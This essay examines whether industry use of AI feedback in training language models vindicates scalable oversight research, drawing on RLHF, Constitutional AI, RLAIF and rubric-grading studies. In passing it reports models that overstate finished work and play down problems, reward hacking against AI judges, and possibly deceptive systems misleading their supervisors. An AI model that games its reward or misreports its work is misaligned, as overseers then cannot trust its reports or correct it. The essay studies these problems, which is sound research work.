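# Whether industry uptake of AI feedback vindicates scalable oversight research

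## Scalable oversight and training from feedback

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It matters to companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models partly by judging their answers and rewarding the better ones. Paid people did this judging at first, but AI models now do much of it, a practice called AI feedback. Researchers disagree about whether this change is a commercial success for scalable oversight. Much of the disagreement stems from the term's two meanings and from the kind of task the AI models are judging.

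### How a model learns from feedback

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large model at this stage. Given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush and then went on to governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first train such a model on sample questions with good answers, so that it replies instead of rambling. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of the model's answers they prefer.

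Lambert compares two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests one quick run-through and a point or two to get across, and then tells the user to rest. The advice is nearly the same, but most people would prefer one of the replies and would struggle to write down the rule behind their choice. RLHF doesn't need that rule, because a labeller only has to read both replies and pick one. The record of that choice is a preference label.

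Developers cannot put a person behind every answer that the model produces during training, so they train a second model to predict the labels. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model that puts out a single number, a score, in place of text. The standard way of fitting it assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

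P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices labellers made. Suppose a labeller picked the warm reply, but the reward model had scored it one point below the brisk one and so gave that choice about a 27% chance. Training then raises the warm reply's score relative to the brisk one's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the main starting point of modern RLHF, compares the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

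In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point. Without this or a similar restraint, the model tends towards reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the developers wanted the signal to measure.

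Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI gave this recipe its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time on some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

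Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from and about 70% of those made by other labellers, so they matched a labeller's choice about as often as another labeller would.

This training process runs the same way whoever supplies the labels, and a reward model fits mistaken labels as readily as correct ones. A developer can therefore replace human labellers with an AI model without changing much else, and training will run just as smoothly if that model is a poor judge.

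### Two meanings of scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed scalable oversight among five practical problems that could lead to accidents with AI. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a room that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. The owner is able to judge the room that carefully, but doesn't have time to do so for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from visible dirt may push the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues define the problem as how to get the most from a limited "oversight budget".

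One remedy Amodei and colleagues proposed was to train a model to predict a person's evaluations from a few examples, then use its estimates in place of the person's for all the rest. This is essentially a reward model, and Christiano and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, built one the following year. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a hand-written rule. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues say their method reduces the amount of human oversight needed enough to make it practical for the most advanced systems of the day. Ordinary RLHF is therefore already a form of scalable oversight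 by the 2016 definition.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines scalable oversight as the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Extra time does not make up for knowledge that the system has and the supervisor lacks, and the system may also be deliberately misleading the supervisor. Bowman and colleagues expect methods like RLHF to need further development before they work reliably under those conditions.

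Their example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a group of people with no medical training who must get sound medical advice from a language model. The group is not allowed to consult clinicians or medical texts. Clinicians grade the outcome only at the end, to show whether the group's method works, so that people could later rely on it where there is no expert to ask.

An unlimited payroll would solve the problem with the cleaning robot, because enough inspectors could work enough hours. It would not solve the medical group's problem if the new people also had no medical training.

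Researchers have nonetheless conflated the two meanings. Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper when they introduce the term, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explicitly shifts the meaning, arguing that once AI reaches general intelligence, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort. Surveys tend to include both meanings. *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate, while *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts with limited resources and bandwidth, then adds potentially superhuman systems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Amodei and colleagues with a question about systems too capable for people to assess, which is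 much closer to what Bowman and colleagues wrote. Work on particular techniques now also tends to use the term as Bowman and colleagues do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is about tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

The older problem remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote both definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments are an indirect measure of attention, but the trend fits their argument. A firm in that position would need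 help reading the code even if its engineers could understand every line.

Whether AI feedback counts as a success for scalable oversight depends on what the term means. If it means making limited human judgement go further, an AI model that labels answers cheaply and about as well as a person is already a success. If it means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, cheap labels count only where they stay correct on work that people could not have judged. Surveys often class AI feedback as scalable oversight without imposing that condition. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) does so, citing Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a model to give feedback according to written principles. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) also lists AI feedback among the field's methods, but distinguishes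 its own proposal from "merely" cheaper labelling.

### Which tasks people can judge

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that AI progress lets models do ever harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where models can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

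Leike returned to the theme in a second talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Some tasks have an outcome that anyone can observe, such as what happens when code runs. Others are fuzzy and may have no single clear answer. His examples are judging which of two replies is better, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent harmed a person during a long series of actions. He said these judgements were, in general, not yet too hard and developers could pay people to make them, but he did not expect that to last.

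Tasks without crisp answers vary a good deal in who can judge them, and four kinds are worth keeping apart.

| Kind of task | Example | Who can label it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for anyone to judge | Which reply better suits a person panicking about a presentation | Almost any careful reader |
| Judgeable by an expert | Whether medical advice is sound | A clinician |
| Hard to check even for experts | Whether an economic policy is a good one | Experts, slowly and with disagreement |
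| Beyond any human judge | Whether a finding that draws on many specialities holds up as a whole | No available person without help |

Leike gave the example of economic policy, doubting that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good. He considered alignment research similar, since it often has no known correct answers to check it against. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes work that no single expert can verify from end to end, though specialists may still be able to say something about their own part. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle by definition to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so they also struggle to tell whether an oversight method has succeeded.

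A task can become easier to judge when the judge gets help. Leike's example is a model that writes an entire codebase. Reviewers will miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a line and names an input that breaks it, they can confirm the fault fairly easily. Leike sees this as an instance of a general rule, with exceptions, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He imagined that people would train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He acknowledges a weakness in this plan, which is that the assistant soon does work that people cannot evaluate directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust it.

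The table does not include verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check. Leike remarked that nobody has to understand the winning strategy in chess, because anyone can see who won. A system can therefore train far past human skill at chess without any human judging its moves. Lambert treats this kind of training as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. That progress is poor evidence about AI feedback, because the reward came from a check on the answer and required no judgement from a human or an AI.

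Real work often combines qualities that are easy to check with qualities that are hard to check. A program may pass every test and still be hard to maintain, or do something slightly different from what the customer wanted, and the tests would not reveal either problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, reports that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one author's experience of using the models, not a controlled measurement, but it suggests that these problems occur mostly where reviewers have the most to read and are least likely to notice them.

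## The claim of vindication, the reply, and how to test them

Some people in the alignment field take the uptake of AI feedback as evidence that research on scalable oversight pays for itself. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Oversight researchers developed AI feedback.
2. Firms adopted AI feedback because it pays, by making models better or cheaper to train.
3. So oversight research pays.
4. Firms fund research that pays.
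5. So commercial pressure will fund more oversight research, including research on supervising systems that outperform people.

Steps 1 and 2 concern past events, and documents can largely settle them. Step 5 is a forecast, and it matters most to anyone deciding whether to fund oversight research or leave it to the firms.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

The argument answers an old worry that safe AI would lose out to unsafe AI because of the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money a developer loses by making a model aligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers debate, describes two extremes. Either a developer loses nothing by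 aligning a system and has no reason to skip it, or alignment removes all of the system's performance and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit at all.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the same forum, adds that alignment may make a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which makes a model's answers less toxic and dangerous and the model itself far more useful. The leading developers all adopted it, probably more to stay competitive than out of concern about catastrophe. The post also cites a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved larger ones. That pattern supports the optimists' view, since the most valuable commercial models are large.

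Feedback narrows what a model writes towards answers that people want, which makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) explicitly extends the argument to AI feedback. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, says developers use RLHF and AI feedback because competition requires it, whether or not they care about alignment. It lists ten research results in which it says alignment techniques improved performance. One involves Shepherd, a fairly small model from Meta that critiques other models' answers. Human evaluators and GPT-4 preferred its critiques to those of much larger models.

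The list is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes a method in which a model generates, recombines and refines candidate answers to a planning problem, which AE Studio counts as aligning the model's reasoning process. Almost any improvement to a model would count as alignment by that standard. Several other examples come from mathematics, where answers are often easy to check. AE Studio also has an interest in the conclusion because it wants more funding for the kind of research it does.

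The 2024 post is more cautious, conceding that RLHF probably won't scale and calling the whole idea "fairly speculative and optimistic". One commenter questioned whether RLHF's gains come from alignment at all, on the grounds that the people who compare answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that the model would probably be at least as capable if a developer told them to reward helpfulness alone. The post's authors replied that some techniques improve both by their nature and that RLHF is the best example. The commenter's point is still hard to dismiss for AI feedback, because a developer can instruct an AI judge to reward whatever makes the product sell.

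Some optimists now go further. *No, alignment isn’t solved* (Transformer, 2026), which argues against them, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If these optimists are right, it matters less whether step 5 is true, because the world may not need much more oversight research.

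### Leike's three taxes

Whether alignment is worthwhile depends on which of its drawbacks one counts. Jan Leike separated three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses by being aligned. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing an aligned model needs, when in use, to match the unaligned one. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest does 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the work, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% because he counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.) He thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals had, and the rivals attracted more users, although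 Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too.

The alignment tax can be positive on one measure and negative on another. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training text back into the training. Most of OpenAI's customers still preferred InstructGPT, because GPT-3 hadn't been trained to help them.

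A development tax is the cost of researchers, labellers and computing. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense does not depend on the model's size, so it is a smaller share of a larger model's cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. AI feedback could reduce both taxes, because developers who use it need to hire fewer people and wait for fewer human labels.

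Leike then points to a flaw in this accounting. He expects present techniques to stop working once people struggle to evaluate the tasks, so speeding up current training won't shorten the work on later models. Developers were still building the infrastructure for the AI-assisted evaluation he wants to use instead. A negative tax on current methods is therefore weak evidence about the tax on the methods that will have to replace them.

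High taxes do not necessarily rule those methods out for every use. Leike expects AI systems to do alignment research, where they would not compete for customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to 11% of the cost of developing the model. A developer might accept that increase even if no customer would pay the same tax on a product.

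### The reply

The reply to the optimists grants that AI feedback is useful and attacks the move from step 2 to step 3:

1. Oversight research has two aims, which are to make limited human judgement go further and to supervise work that no available person could judge.
2. Firms adopted AI feedback for work that people can judge.
3. Success on work that people can judge does not show that a method stays accurate on work they cannot.
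4. So the uptake of AI feedback confirms one part of the programme and leaves beyond-human supervision untested.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, supports the second premise in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned, but says developers have not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Developers can correct a fault and try again when a person can read a record of the model's actions and see what went wrong, but not when the actions are too complex to follow. Hubinger says reviewers already use AI help on long records, but only because there is so much to read. He was judging the models of late 2025, so the premise needs fresh evidence as models improve.

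The reply goes too far if it treats the two aims as unrelated. Christiano explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he worked on RLHF as a step towards more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Debate also requires such training, so the success of RLHF removed one reason to expect debate to fail. It did not show that a judge who cannot do the task would pick the right side.

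### Would firms have done the work anyway?

The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that developers should avoid building AI systems for jobs whose results people cannot competently judge, such as running a company. On that view, research that makes such systems trainable looks mostly like capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. The post's larger objection is that the safety argument is circular, because it relies on the safety of the AI assistant that helped people check the system, and nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant.

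One commenter argued that companies will do scalable oversight research without encouragement. The commenter expected that as models improve, companies will badly want training methods that go beyond human ability, and their capabilities researchers will make finding them the main goal. The commenter would rather alignment researchers worked on supervision for particular matters of human value, such as wellbeing. Another commenter defended the research, arguing that if developers keep building smarter models but can train them only on signals from the outside world, the models will learn to manipulate those signals. This commenter thought the danger comes from the models' capabilities, so refusing to align them on complex tasks would not remove it.

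The more profitable a method is, the more likely it is that some firm would have developed it without oversight researchers. Profitability therefore supports the forecast in step 5 of the optimist argument, but it also weakens the case that the research needed funding from anyone other than firms.

RLHF is a partial test. Christiano thinks someone would have developed it eventually, and guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. He also thought in 2023 that RLHF made little difference overall, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF had been the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They added that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came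 out. Both may be right about the timing. If so, the research brought RLHF forward by an unknown amount.

Firms can also miss methods that would have been worth adopting. Training models to debate involves many small design choices and expensive trials, so a first attempt may well disappoint. Earlier research could determine whether a firm adopts such a method or gives up after one try.

### What "vindicate" can mean

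Someone who says that uptake vindicates oversight research may mean that the technique works, that the research was worth funding, or that the market will supply the rest. These claims need different evidence.

Uptake is fairly good evidence that a technique works for the job developers gave it. Firms compare training methods constantly and usually drop those that make a model worse in ways they can measure.

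Industry uptake is much weaker evidence that the research was worth funding, which depends on what would have happened without the research and on which problems it addressed. Christiano defends his own work on RLHF but rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He wants researchers to show that each project helps with an important failure. One of his examples is training AI systems to answer more correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. By his test, developing a highly profitable method could still have been a poor use of a safety grant.

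The market will supply the rest only if firms notice that they need beyond-human supervision and expect to earn something from it. Customers can tell when a program crashes, but they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, in which case firms can profit from either. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the related point that developers can ultimately check progress in capabilities against revenue, but can assess alignment only with fallible human judgement. Some work that is hard to judge can be checked later, as a forecast can when its date arrives, and firms have a reason to collect the results. There is no such date for checking whether a plan for aligning AI is sound, and Redwood Research's essay accordingly predicts that commercial incentives will help but not solve the problem. Factors other than competition also matter, however. A few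 rich firms may be able to absorb an alignment tax, and governments could require them to do so.

### Six questions for the evidence

| Question | What would support the claim of vindication | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the methods come from oversight research? | Developers use methods that oversight researchers published first | Product teams found the same methods independently |
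| Why did firms adopt them? | Developers report better models or lower costs | Developers accept a loss for the sake of safety, or follow fashion |
| Do they work on harder tasks? | AI judges stay accurate where most people cannot judge | Accuracy falls as tasks get harder |
| Do they hold up as training reward? | Independent ratings rise along with the AI judge's scores | Scores rise while independent ratings stall or fall |
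| Have they replaced skilled human judgement? | Firms need fewer expert labels and quality holds | Firms keep buying more expert judgement for the same tasks |
| Have firms used or funded beyond-human supervision? | Production training includes it, or firms pay for sustained research on it | Firms leave it in research papers and cut the teams |

It is easy to misread a method's origin when oversight researchers work inside the firms that use it. Christiano recalls that his team at OpenAI refined its RLHF work until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to products. His account clearly traces the use of RLHF in products to that team's research, but a similar claim about AI feedback needs separate evidence.

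A firm's motive for adopting AI feedback affects what it will buy next. A firm that wanted to save on labelling has no obvious reason to pay for costlier supervision once labels are cheap, whereas one that adopted AI feedback because human labels had become unreliable would have a reason. Evidence of savings therefore supports step 2 but lends little support to step 5.

Tests on harder tasks have to use substitutes for work that humans can't judge, as in the example of the medical group, where clinicians grade the results. A good result on such a test is encouraging, but it may not carry over to questions that no expert can answer.

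An AI judge can also assess a fixed set of answers well but fail as a training reward, because the model being trained may exploit mistakes in the judge that the fixed set never revealed (reward hacking). Only a check that plays no part in the training can detect this.

Rising spending on human experts is ambiguous by itself, because AI judges may fail without them or firms may be training models on far more subjects than before. Knowing what the experts do helps, since an expert who writes a rubric that an AI judge applies thousands of times is still supplying the judgement.

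Funding research is also different from using its results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on using language models to do research on aligning models smarter than people. This is evidence that Anthropic funds such research, but not that it trains its products with the resulting methods. Developers don't disclose everything about their training, though, so a lack of published examples is only weak evidence that they don't use such methods.

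## How AI feedback replaces human labels, and what it saves

Two early papers, from Anthropic and Google, showed that a language model can replace people in labeling preferences for ordinary chatbot tasks. The models they used are long out of date, but their procedures are still the easiest way to see what a developer replaces and what it keeps.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would go along with most harmful requests.

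The method begins with a prompt meant to provoke a bad answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hack.

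Bai and colleagues call each pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, a principle, and the full set the "constitution". They describe it as on the order of ten principles, though they wrote 16 for this stage, many of them similar, and picked one at random for each revision. People wrote about 42,000 of the prompts and a model generated another 140,000. After revising the answer to each prompt four times, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on the revised answers, adding helpful answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

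The critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models also did about as well when they were asked to revise without writing a critique first. The success of this stage is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the flaws in its own work.

Reinforcement learning comes next:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
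2. A second model, the labeller, reads the conversation, both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to say.
3. The labeller answers a multiple-choice question about which answer fits the principle better, and its probabilities for A and B become the preference label.
4. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

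AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. People had also supplied the helpfulness labels used to train the starting model, and the researchers wrote the principles and worked examples in the AI labeller's instructions.

When the labeller reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping the labels' probabilities between 40% and 60%.

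To test whether a model could do the labelling, the researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers, about half of them deliberately difficult, and decided which answer in each pair was better. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped them further. The largest came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Crowdworkers then talked to the finished assistants and chose between two replies at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels. They also almost never dodged sensitive questions, which the assistants trained on human labels often did.

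This comparison probably makes AI feedback look better than it is. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked crowdworkers only which answer was more harmful, and this rewarded evasive replies. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with the question and explained any objection. Some of the gap may therefore come from the changed instructions. Too much training on AI feedback also led the assistant to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

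### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) came much closer than Bai and colleagues to testing AI labels against human labels with everything else held equal. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled, then trained one small model with the human labels and another with the AI labels. They did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones.

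To label a pair of summaries, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the original post, both summaries and some instructions, in a prompt that ended with "Preferred Summary=". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives 63% to "1" and 27% to "2". Only these two tokens count, so the first summary's share is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 70%. The researchers then swapped the two summaries and ran the prompt again, because the order can affect the result. If the same summary gets 50% this time, its average is 60%. This average is a soft label, which records the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

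The reward model learns from soft labels by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. If q is the labeller's probability that answer A is better and P is the reward model's, the loss for that pair is:

Loss = −[q × log P + (1 − q) × log(1 − P)]

An ordinary human label sets q, the target probability that response A is better than B, to 1 or 0, and the loss keeps falling as the reward model becomes more certain of the labeller's choice. With q = 0.6, the loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the reward model's own probability, P, is also 0.6. Under the scoring formula used in RLHF, P is 0.6 when A scores about 0.4 points above B. A reward model that scored A two points above B would have P = 0.88 and a loss of about 0.93, so training would narrow the gap.

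Lee and colleagues also tried doing without a reward model. In this version, an AI judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the reinforcement learning is running. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one:

Score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1. Direct scoring avoids a weakness of reward models, which are trained on answers written before reinforcement learning starts and become less reliable as the model's answers change.

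People judged the results, and the table shows how often they preferred the first model named to the second. The starting model is what each trained model was before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scoring against starting model | 74% | 66% |

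For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply separately. They judged 88% of replies harmless for the model trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. Both kinds of training also made summaries longer, which can impress evaluators. Adjusting for length cut the summarisation win rates over the starting model to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, leaving them roughly equal.

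PaLM 2's labels matched the human ones on 78% of summary pairs. In earlier research, people agreed with each other on 73–77%. However, Lee and colleagues counted only pairs where the human labeller was confident, which probably raised the 78% figure. Reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices than those trained on human labels, by five percentage points on summaries and eight on helpful replies. People nonetheless liked the finished models equally, so a reward model's accuracy doesn't fully predict how useful it will be in training.

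Almost any careful reader can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so these results don't show how AI labels compare with human labels on harder tasks.

### What has changed since

In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default after early debate about whether it worked. He thinks AI-generated training data became practical only with models as good as GPT-4, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to supervise others. Besides labeling preferences, models now write prompts, produce example answers and check results.

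Developers still use human preference labels, and Lambert says the leading companies still treat them as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Averaging over many labels tends to remove noise but not a consistent bias. More recent research has found that sending most comparisons to a model and the hard ones to people works best. That conclusion is less sweeping than the early papers suggested, and it fits the view that AI labels are most reliable where judging is easy.

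### Grading against a rubric

A preference label records which answer is better, but not why. A newer form of AI feedback uses a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to one answer at a time. Rubrics suit questions with several requirements and no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

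Score = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Common mistakes, or pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake. Here is how those weights would apply to two answers to a person with sudden chest pain, using an invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
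|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids claiming a certain diagnosis (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer B leaves out the most important advice but still scores 0.66, because points for less important criteria make up for the omission. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got better overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, although this makes it harder to see how the judge reached its score.

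A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each training prompt, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored well. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher than a model trained with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. However, GPT-4o mini supplied both the training scores and the HealthBench grades, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The gain was only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but that result is more trustworthy because the correct answers are known and grading hardly depends on a judge.

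Language models wrote most of these rubrics from reference answers. In a smaller test on HealthBench, training with such rubrics led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for training with the physicians' own rubrics. When the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. A model could therefore take over writing the criteria, but it wrote noticeably better ones when someone had already supplied a good answer.

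Researchers have since changed how points are combined. *EvoRubrics* (2026) divides an answer's total by the highest positive score available, which allows for criteria that subtract points, and trains a second model to write new rubrics as the answers improve. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method from exam design. The method treats the pattern of criteria met as evidence of the answer's overall quality, so a criterion counts for more if it sharply separates good answers from bad ones. It also selects which criteria are worth checking, so the judge needs fewer requests.

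### What 100,000 labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling one pair of summaries at 2023 prices. Google's labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and the post and its two summaries came to 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67. For the AI label they used the price of GPT-4, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. Each label took two requests, one for each order of the summaries, with 830 tokens read and 61 written each time:

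2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057

At those rates, 100,000 labels would cost $67,000 from people and about $5,700 from GPT-4.

The same job requires a model to read 166 million tokens and write 12.2 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so all 100,000 labels would cost $22.70 at current prices. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, would cost $1,816. A developer who can wait for the results pays half. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku, while its larger GPT-6 Astra would cost $2,270.

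These figures assume that the model writes only 61 tokens each time. If Fable instead wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each request, the bill would rise to about $17,300. An expensive reasoning model can bring the cost closer to that of human labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares ways of labelling the opinions in a text, estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, while three crowdworkers together cost £0.41. A model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

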